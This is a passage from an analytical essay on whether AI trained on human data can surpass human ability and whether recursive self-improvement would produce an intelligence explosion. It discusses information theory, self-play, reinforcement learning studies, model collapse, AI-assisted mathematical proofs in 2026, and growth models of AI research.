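Benzon may be right that the first superintelligent machine would have to build its knowledge from the inside. But a second could be made by copying the first, and could be running within the hour. If people could be copied this way, one person would go through medical school and every hospital in the world could employ that doctor the next day. The comparison with a child is therefore a reasonable guide to how a machine first comes to know things, but it is misleading about how long it takes to produce many machines with the same knowledge.

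Copying also weakens the objection in the Idle Words talk that a self-improving machine might have to relearn everything with each new design. If the new version keeps the old weights, it starts with the old knowledge. If its design is too different for that, it can train on the old version's output, as DeepSeek's student models did with 800,000 examples. It would then need other sources only for knowledge the old version lacked.

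Rebuilding knowledge has the advantage of producing variety. Doctors who trained separately will make different mistakes and can correct one another, whereas all copies of a model that misunderstands a disease will misunderstand it in the same way. Children who learn a subject afresh also sometimes see it differently from their teachers. Developers can get some of this variety by training several models from different starting points, but those models cannot then pool what they learn by averaging their weights.

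## Whether a system trained on human work can surpass it

A machine can pass on knowledge only after some machine has acquired it, and language models acquire most of theirs from human writing. A model that learns to predict what people write should write about as well as they do, mistakes included. This suggests that a system trained on human records could at best equal its sources.

Even if a system trained on human work could do no better than the best person in each field, it could combine the abilities of millions of people. A model that matched the best chemist at chemistry and the best lawyer at law would be more capable overall than anyone alive. But a system that only matched the best people would not be a superintelligence.

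### The data-processing inequality

Information theory supplies a formal version of the argument. The mutual information I(X; D) is the number of bits by which knowing D reduces uncertainty about X. According to the data-processing inequality, if someone computes Z from D alone, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D).

Processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. A model trained on everything people have written about the world therefore cannot contain more information about the world than that writing does.

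Suppose someone flips a fair coin out of sight, so there is one bit of information to learn. A witness who is right 90% of the time reports the result, and the report carries 0.53 bits about the coin. If a clerk then copies the report but gets it wrong one time in ten, the copy carries 0.32 bits. A perfect copy would preserve all 0.53 bits, but no clerk could raise that figure by studying the report more cleverly.

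A second witness could raise it. If another person watches the coin independently and is also right 90% of the time, the two reports together carry 0.74 bits. According to *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), the inequality holds only "in the absence of additional information sources". *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies this condition to models that learn from text they generated themselves. The inequality limits such training if no information enters from outside, but a proof checker or a game's rules can add information, as the second witness does. Randomness alone cannot, because a model that tries random ideas learns nothing about the world unless something outside the model distinguishes the good ideas from the bad.

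The inequality also does not account for limits on computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. The message and its encrypted form carry the same information in the formal sense, because anyone with unlimited computing power could work out one from the other. But a person can read the message only after it is decrypted, so decryption makes the information usable without adding any.

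Mathematics is an extreme case. The usual axioms fit on a page, and they imply every theorem that mathematicians have derived from them, so by this measure proving a theorem adds no information. If the inequality ruled out mathematical discovery by machines, it would also rule it out for people.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a different measure, epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They illustrate it with Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. Running the rules produces recognisable objects, including some that travel across the grid. An observer with unlimited computing power would not need to know about these objects, because it could calculate every cell. A limited observer does better by learning what the objects are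 and how they move, although the rules contain no description of them. In this sense computation can create information, though Finzi and colleagues caution that the extra structure may not be useful for a particular task.

The formal argument still shows only that a machine cannot learn facts that leave no trace in its data. For example, it cannot work out the name of a stranger's cat from published text that never mentions it. But it could know a great many consequences of the data that nobody has worked out.

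### Averaging out mistakes

The simplest way past the ceiling needs no outside information at all. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, began by proving that plain imitation cannot beat the best expert. Suppose k experts contribute equally to the training data, and a model learns to imitate them perfectly. Its average score is then

R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k,

where R₁ is the first expert's average score, and so on. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so at least one expert does as well as the model or better.

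The result changes when the model stops imitating the full range of answers. Developers can set a model's temperature, which controls how strongly it favours its most probable output. In a chess position where 40% of players find the best move and 10% choose each of six bad ones, a perfect imitator plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, the model always plays the most popular move, which here is the best one. This is like letting the players vote on the move.

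Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess games from the website Lichess. They trained small models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received the moves as text, without a board or an explanation of the rules, and then played 300 games each against the chess program Stockfish. With the temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, where an individual player might have blundered.

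The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its sources, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its training games. A vote corrects mistakes only if different people make different ones. If most players misjudge a position in the same way, a low temperature makes the mistake certain. A vote also can't find a move that hardly anyone considers. Averaging the moves of many weak players can produce play at the level of an ordinary amateur, but averaging the moves of grandmasters is unlikely to produce play far beyond a grandmaster's.

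*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), by Natalie Abreu and colleagues, describes two more ways a model can surpass the experts it learns from, besides averaging out their errors. It can rely on different experts for different questions, and it can combine facts that no single expert knew in full. If one author knows who taught a composer and another knows where that teacher was born, a model trained on the writing of both could say where the composer's teacher came from, even if neither author could alone.

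### Learning without human examples

Self-play goes further because it removes the human examples. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It had learned partly from records of human games. In October 2017, David Silver and colleagues at the company described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that learned without any. It worked like this:

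1. A neural network starts with random weights. For any position it gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue. The network guides them towards moves that look promising or that the search has rarely tried.
3. The program counts how often the search chose each move. These counts are usually a better guide than the network's first guess, because the search has looked ahead.
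4. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules determine the winner.
5. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's first guess comes closer to the search counts and its forecast comes closer to the real result.
6. The improved network guides the next round of games.

For each position, training reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty that discourages large weights. Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the network's forecast, π is the share of the search that went to each move, and p is the probability the network gave that move. The first term penalises bad forecasts. The second penalises the network for giving a low probability to moves that the search preferred.

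AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted human professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard opening sequences and later abandoned some for its own.

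People supplied the rules, the network's design and the learning method, but none of the strategy. So the ceiling argument is false for Go. The game is an unusually favourable case, though, because a computer can simulate it perfectly and the rules always determine a winner. A program can also play at a superhuman level and still have odd gaps. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a top program that had also learned through self-play. He slowly encircled its stones, exploiting a weakness that another program had discovered.

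Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI in general will take the same path, with agents learning mostly from the results of their own actions. They point to DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker. They also make a good argument against relying on human records alone. A machine trained to imitate human thought 300 years ago might have reasoned in terms of Newton's mechanics, but imitation would never have led it to quantum mechanics, which people discovered through experiments that contradicted their beliefs.

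### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Language models start from human text, so reinforcement learning might only make them better at producing what they could already produce. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for this view. It compares base models, which have had only pretraining, with versions trained further against a verifier.

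Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 5% of its attempts and problem B in 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives:

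| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, 1 attempt | 5% | 90% |
| Problem B, 1 attempt | 1% | 0% |
| pass@1 (average) | 3% | 45% |
| Problem A, 256 attempts | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Problem B, 256 attempts | 92% | 0% |
| pass@256 (average) | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to somebody who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems in total.

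Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models also gave fairly high probabilities to the trained models' reasoning, which suggests that training made existing lines of reasoning more likely and did not create new ones. Distillation from a stronger model did extend what a model could solve.

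A model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number through bad reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) went beyond spot checks and counted an attempt as successful only if another model judged the reasoning correct as well as the answer. On this stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model even with many attempts.

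Others replied that the training had been too short or too narrow. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) continued reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model could solve some kinds of puzzle that the base model failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, provides a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new reasoning reliable. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for models from three families. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the teacher supplied some of the new reasoning, which Yue and colleagues had already granted that teachers can do.

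The original finding is probably right about the short training runs it covered, but it does not establish a ceiling at human level. A base model's 256 attempts can include solutions that no person has found. Improving a model's reliability on steps it can already do also matters a great deal in long tasks. Suppose a proof has 500 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about one in 10²³. If training raises the success rate to 99.9% a step, the chance becomes 61%. Training would then put the proof within practical reach, though the base model could already produce it in principle.

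### Model collapse

A model that learns from its own output without a verifier can get worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2024 and called it model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

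When each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output, rare things disappear first. A word that occurs once per thousand words on average has a 37% chance of being absent from a 1,000-word sample. A model trained only on that sample may never produce the word, and then no later generation can learn it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a loss of entropy, or variety, and points out that it would affect even a model that understood itself perfectly.

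But developers do not have to throw away the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of it in each generation, the decline was much smaller. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each one replaces the last. If the data accumulate, the error after n generations is

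E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

where E is the error of the first generation. The sum never exceeds π²/6, so the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value. Experiments with language models also showed no collapse when the data accumulated. This answers the fear of steady decay, but a model that avoids getting worse has not yet got better.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues more generally that pure self-imitation never leads to improvement. If a model trains on unlimited samples of its own output, the best fit to those samples is the existing model, so training does not change it. With limited samples, it may collapse. The paper's subtitle states that self-improvement is "not near" without new methods for building explicit symbolic models. But its conclusion acknowledges that outside data, tools, formal rules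 or feedback from an environment change the process, which needs a separate analysis. Developers use all of these, so the proof about pure self-imitation does not apply to the systems they are building.

The quality of feedback matters a great deal. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* reports that models that criticise and revise their own writing usually stop improving after a few rounds, and that they often fail to correct a mistake even when shown where it is.

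### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026, machines answered several questions that the best human experts had failed to answer, which should not be possible if human records set an upper limit on what machines can do. People contributed to each result in different ways, so some results are stronger evidence than others of what machines can do alone.

The first was the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Among n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A straight row gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2n. Erdős found a grid that gives slightly more, and he conjectured that no arrangement could beat n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. As OpenAI (2026) explains, the model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero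 and infinitely many values of n, and the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

The model, which was not specialised for mathematics, wrote the original proof in one go, though people chose the problem and later improved the presentation. Alon, Bloom and colleagues checked the argument and published a simpler version in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. Erdős's grid can be described with numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with numbers from more elaborate systems that specialists in another branch of mathematics already knew well.

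One could therefore object that the model only recombined human ideas. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the remarks, proposes to measure a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. Here the hints might begin with "look for a counterexample" and "generalize the best known construction", and he guesses that the full list would be fairly short. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. His co-author Thomas Bloom explains that people had missed the result because finding it required a mathematician to doubt Erdős, put serious time into an unpromising approach, and know the right part of number theory. Human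 mathematicians had the necessary ideas for decades but did not combine them, so recombining those ideas was enough for the model to surpass human mathematicians.

People did more to steer the work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September, OpenAI's agents proved that a smooth flow can break down by reaching unlimited speed in a finite time, if a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. This is one of the outcomes the official Millennium Prize problem accepts as a solution. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff assigned separate groups of agents to look for a proof and a disproof. When some agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff gave that solution to the others and moved more agents to Navier–Stokes. They also used the company's coding tool to collect the best ideas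 from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours.

Credit for the proof is also disputed, and the computer check can settle only whether OpenAI's proof is correct, not where its ideas came from. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours that turned out to concern Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. The company denies that its staff or agents saw the two mathematicians' unpublished work. It cannot rule out that data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster have since proved a stronger result.

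Machines seem to have worked more independently on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of conditions, each joining at most three true-or-false variables with "or", and asks whether any set of values satisfies them all. The hypothesis held that the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it on 16 October. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n), which eventually grows more slowly than any exponential. Ignoring constant factors, the algorithm overtakes one that needs exp(n/10) steps only when √log n exceeds 10, which means more than 10⁴³ variables, so the discovery will not speed up any real program soon.

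Anthropic reports that its model found the core of its algorithm without human input, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). People did more of the later work. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* describes how three outside scientists spent ten days making OpenAI's proof readable. Both companies checked their results in Lean. The version of OpenAI's proof that Lean checked has a slightly weaker time limit than the written paper, but Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that it still refutes the hypothesis.

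The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of the four. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points on a single line. This would tightly constrain how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof on 20 November 2026.

In this case a human expert supplied an important part of the idea. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reproduces Alpöge's account of how he set out to combine two ideas that already worked in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. He says Claude then made dozens of advances that astonished him and "far outpaced" him near the end. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him admitting that he published before mastering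 the surrounding mathematics.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and volunteers from the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library verified it within a day. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis and not some similar statement, and separate proof checkers then confirmed the reasoning. The proof is correct, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard notes that no human yet fully understands it.

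Nobody can yet say how original the new proof is. In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, Terence Tao said he expected any proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found mostly familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. His first impression of the new proof was that its ideas were completely different, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

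These results refute the ceiling argument for mathematics. The unit distance proof is probably the best evidence of what a model can do alone, because people did so little before the model had finished. The Riemann proof was much harder, but it shows what a model can do with a gifted specialist. The Exponential Time refutation makes it hard to defend the claim that machines always need such people to choose the direction.

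### Fields without a verifier

A breakthrough of this kind was most likely in mathematics, because a proof checker verifies results so reliably. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That includes a lot of programming and engineering and some of the work of improving AI, but not obviously diplomacy or literary criticism.

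Understanding AI takes seriously the possibility that machines will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. METR failed to get useful evaluation designs from public models, which is some evidence for such a gap. Besides solving problems, mathematicians choose definitions and decide which questions are interesting. Gowers guesses that AI will reach a high level at these tasks too.

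Abilities that a model learns with a verifier may carry over to tasks without one. The model that solved the unit distance problem wrote an ordinary proof for human readers, who checked it. A habit of testing an argument for gaps should also help in law or history. But a lawyer also has to judge how a particular court will react, and practice at proving theorems gives little feedback on that.

Many fields have a way to check answers, though it may be slow. A weather forecaster finds out tomorrow whether today's forecast was right. A drug trial may take years, and a government that changes its schools may never find out what would have happened otherwise. Training needs many results, so slow feedback could hold machines back for a long time. It also holds people back, and the best experts in these fields have had only one lifetime of results to learn from.

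Developers can also use human judges in place of a verifier. This can take a model beyond the judges' abilities, because recognising good work is often easier than producing it. Many readers can tell a great novel from a mediocre one without being able to write either. But training also builds the judges' mistakes into the model. If they prefer confident answers to correct ones, training will make the model more confident. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* raises a similar problem about self-improving systems, which depend on an independent evaluator that can also fail.

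The ceiling argument is therefore strongest where no experiment, later event or reliable judge can show which answer is better. In such cases, training gives a machine no clear way to go far beyond the best human opinion. Bostrom's definition includes general wisdom and social skills, so they cannot be left out. But if nothing can identify the better answer, it is also hard to show which people are the best, or that a machine has failed to surpass them.

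## Whether self-improvement runs out

Improving AI is one of the fields where people can check many of the results, because a developer can train a new model and measure how well it does. Machines may therefore become very good at it, which would make recursive self-improvement possible. The statistician I. J. Good described where that might lead. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. His argument goes like this:

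1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine does it better than people.
3. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. That machine can design a better one, and so on.
5. So there is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

The third step does not quite follow, since a machine could be a better designer than any person and still be unable to improve on itself. The last step has a bigger gap. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on the one before, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion requires gains that continue and come faster and faster.

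Good's argument starts with a machine that is already superintelligent, so a failure of the later steps would not show that superintelligence is impossible. Other versions start with a less capable machine. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts with a "seed AI" that is only slightly better than people at solving problems in general. In that version, the machine becomes superintelligent by improving itself, so it matters much more whether self-improvement runs out.

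### The bootstrap fallacy

Researchers tried to build self-improving programs long before language models existed. Some concluded from the failed attempts that no machine could keep improving itself without limit, and they called the belief that one could the bootstrap fallacy. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, examines the arguments for and against their view.

Their main evidence was their experience with two programs Lenat wrote before he started Cyc. AM searched for interesting mathematical concepts, and its successor, Eurisko, could also revise its own rules of thumb. Both made a promising start and then stalled. Animals seem to have limits too. Chimpanzees learn a good deal, but they will never build an AI as intelligent as they are.

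There was also a theoretical argument that a learner fast enough to be useful would be limited in what it could learn. Every learner needs some assumptions about what it will find, which researchers call its inductive bias. Strong assumptions make learning faster but restrict it to cases that fit them. For example, a program that assumes every pattern is a straight line can learn a line from two points, but it will never learn a circle.

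Hall replies with counterexamples. Evolution varies what already exists, much as Lenat's programs did, so by the same reasoning it should have got stuck at single-celled life. He finds the scientific community the most convincing counterexample. A single scientist has limited time and memory and may cling to a mistaken idea for life, but other scientists start from different assumptions, and there seems to be no upper bound on what science as a whole can learn. If engineers can build a machine that thinks as well as a good scientist, they can build a community of such machines.

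This is a good answer to the claim that every learner has a fixed limit, but it does little to show how fast machines would improve themselves. Science has kept growing partly because societies have kept adding scientists and money. Hall expected self-improvement to be fairly slow, because it would need a whole community of machines at the level of research scientists. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". But programming was one of the first skilled jobs that language models learned to do well, which removes one of his reasons for expecting a delay.

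### Clever people and cleverer machines

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related objection in a 2021 New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel's newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, quotes his main example. Many people have an IQ of 130 and a few have 160, but none of them can raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100, which should be easier than creating a genius. Nobody has made animals more intelligent either.

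Hoel doubts that superintelligence is possible, but he does not accept this argument. It mostly shows that brains are hard to modify. Nobody can rewire a person's brain at will, but developers can change any weight in a neural network, train a new network from scratch, and compare as many versions as they can afford. People have used these methods to make each generation of language models much more capable than the last, without becoming more intelligent themselves.

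Chiang's better example is a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions that a computer can run. A compiler that produces fast programs can translate its own code to make a faster version of itself. But when the faster version translates the same code again, the result is no faster. Any further gain requires somebody to think of a better method. An AI that could only apply known techniques more efficiently would get stuck in the same way, so an explosion depends on machines having good research ideas of their own.

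Chiang accepts that recursive self-improvement happens in whole civilisations, but not in individuals. De Vries, in *Until Its Time Comes*, mostly agrees, although he thinks a mistaken assumption undermines the rest of Chiang's essay. The point about civilisations is probably right, but it restricts machines less than it seems to. Developers can run thousands of copies of a model and have them pass results to one another, as OpenAI did for the Navier–Stokes proof. Such a group is closer to Hall's scientific community than to one clever individual.

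### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues against the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and questions only how fast its intelligence would grow after that.

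Defenders of the intelligence explosion assume very fast growth. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad points out that growth often looks like this for a while and then levels off. For example, in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

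Thorstad thinks that growth in AI will slow because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish go first and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. For computer chips, he cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that research productivity, the progress that a given amount of research yields, fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies put far more people and money into the work. Across the whole American economy, they found that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

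Thorstad argues that even machines that are better researchers than people will find research harder once they have solved the easy problems, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. He is right, but how fast AI improves also depends on how much research effort grows. Chip research got 18 times harder, and chips still improved on schedule because research effort grew to match. AI could likewise keep improving on schedule if better machines supply enough additional effort. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing research productivity.

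Bottlenecks can also limit self-improvement. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Thorstad expects at least some parts of AI research, such as building chip factories and supplying them with power, to be hard to speed up. Chips also face physical limits, since the smallest transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom.

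He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has led only to linear growth in ratings. The comparison with ratings is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the scale. On the standard scale, a 400-point lead means that the stronger player can expect to score ten points for every one the weaker player scores, at any level. So if a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially.

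Thorstad's case is stronger when he examines the positive arguments for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a gain in intelligence leads to at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He gave the example of Turing, whose modest advantage over an average person enabled him to design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Bostrom expected rapid gains from, for example, giving a machine much more to read. Thorstad finds such gains plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue through many rounds of improvement.

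### A simple growth model

Bostrom proposed that the rate at which machine intelligence improves equals the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. A simple model makes this precise. Let A be the capability of AI, and suppose that AI does the research. Its proportional growth rate is then

c × A^λ / A^β = c·A^(λ−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much better AI speeds up research, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When A doubles, research effort rises by a factor of 2^λ and the next improvement becomes 2^β times as hard. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller.

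Suppose λ is 0.7, so that each doubling of capability gives about 1.62 times as much research effort. If β is 1, the next doubling is twice as hard and takes about 1.23 times as long. If β is 0.5, it is only 1.41 times as hard and takes about 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| | β = 1 | β = 0.7 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 14.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
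| Tenth doubling | 78 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 30 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

With β at 0.5, the doublings get so short that capability becomes infinite after 7.7 years. That cannot happen, so something the model leaves out, such as energy or the laws of physics, would have to slow growth before then.

The figures from Bloom and colleagues give a rough β for chips. If the number of transistors doubled every two years, it doubled 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014. An 18-fold fall in productivity over that period means that each doubling was about 1.14 times as hard as the last, so β was about 0.19. This is well below the 0.7 assumed for λ, so in Thorstad's own example, ideas got harder to find quite slowly relative to the progress made. But this β is for transistors, not intelligence. If intelligence grows much more slowly than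 computing power, as Thorstad believes, each doubling of intelligence would be far harder.

A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) considers a different formula for growth, in which the speed of improvement is proportional only to the logarithm of a machine's intelligence. Intelligence would then grow only slightly faster than in a straight line. The post's author, who has studied computational complexity theory, finds such diminishing returns very plausible for machine design but says nobody can know for sure.

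### What fixed computing power changes

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and the experiments run on chips. A chip factory takes years to build, so an AI that was improving very quickly would have to rely on existing chips for a while.

Progress could slow down instead of accelerating if AI can increase the supply of ideas but not of experiments. Suppose that ideas and experiments matter equally, so that doubling either one makes progress about 1.41 times as fast. λ then falls from 0.7 to 0.35. With β at 0.5, each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last, instead of 0.87 times. If every new idea needs its own experiment, faster thinking eventually adds nothing to progress.

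In a July note, METR (2026) analysed an eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic researchers produced. One explanation is that AI had made coding at least 23 times as fast, but extra code had little value, so the researchers spent the time they saved on other work that was holding them up. Another is that AI had sped up coding much less and the extra code was very valuable. We can't tell which is right from the amount of code alone.

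Machines can also get more out of the chips they have. A training method that needs half the computation allows twice as many experiments, and a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. But the gain from choosing better is limited. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) compares a researcher who picks the best experiment 10% of the time, and otherwise picks at random, with one who always picks the best. If every experiment takes equally long, the perfect researcher is at most ten times as fast, however rare the good experiments are. A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, but it couldn't be repeated, because a researcher who always picks the best experiment can't choose any better.

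### Measuring research judgement

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well AI models choose experiments. They wrote eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts, and recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The experts and the models proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote everyone's code. Each attempt could use one chip for 40 hours. A model that needed 20 hours to reach a score that took an expert 40 counted as twice as efficient.

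Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, was only 0.03 times as efficient as the best expert. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

By another measure from the same tests, progress did not accelerate. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality, and none contained an important component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so 40 hours is probably too short to test whether models can invent or can only recombine known ideas, as in Chiang's compiler example.

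The tasks were also more clearly defined than most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts' level, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models also did not have to decide which problems were worth working on. But an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so developers could spend far more on each attempt and perhaps get better results.

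The economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI progress can already sustain itself, and Jaffe and Sherburn used their own results to update that estimate. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For progress to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to increase research effort by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual increase at about 9%. In the growth model, this would put λ at a little under 60% of β, too low for an explosion.

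That estimate left out improvements in choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn found that efficiency doubles every 4.6 points on the index, so each point is like having about 15% more computing power for experiments. When they added this, progress could sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues considered plausible for the benefit of better researchers. But this calculation assumes that AI runs the entire laboratory. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, and a small change in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion.

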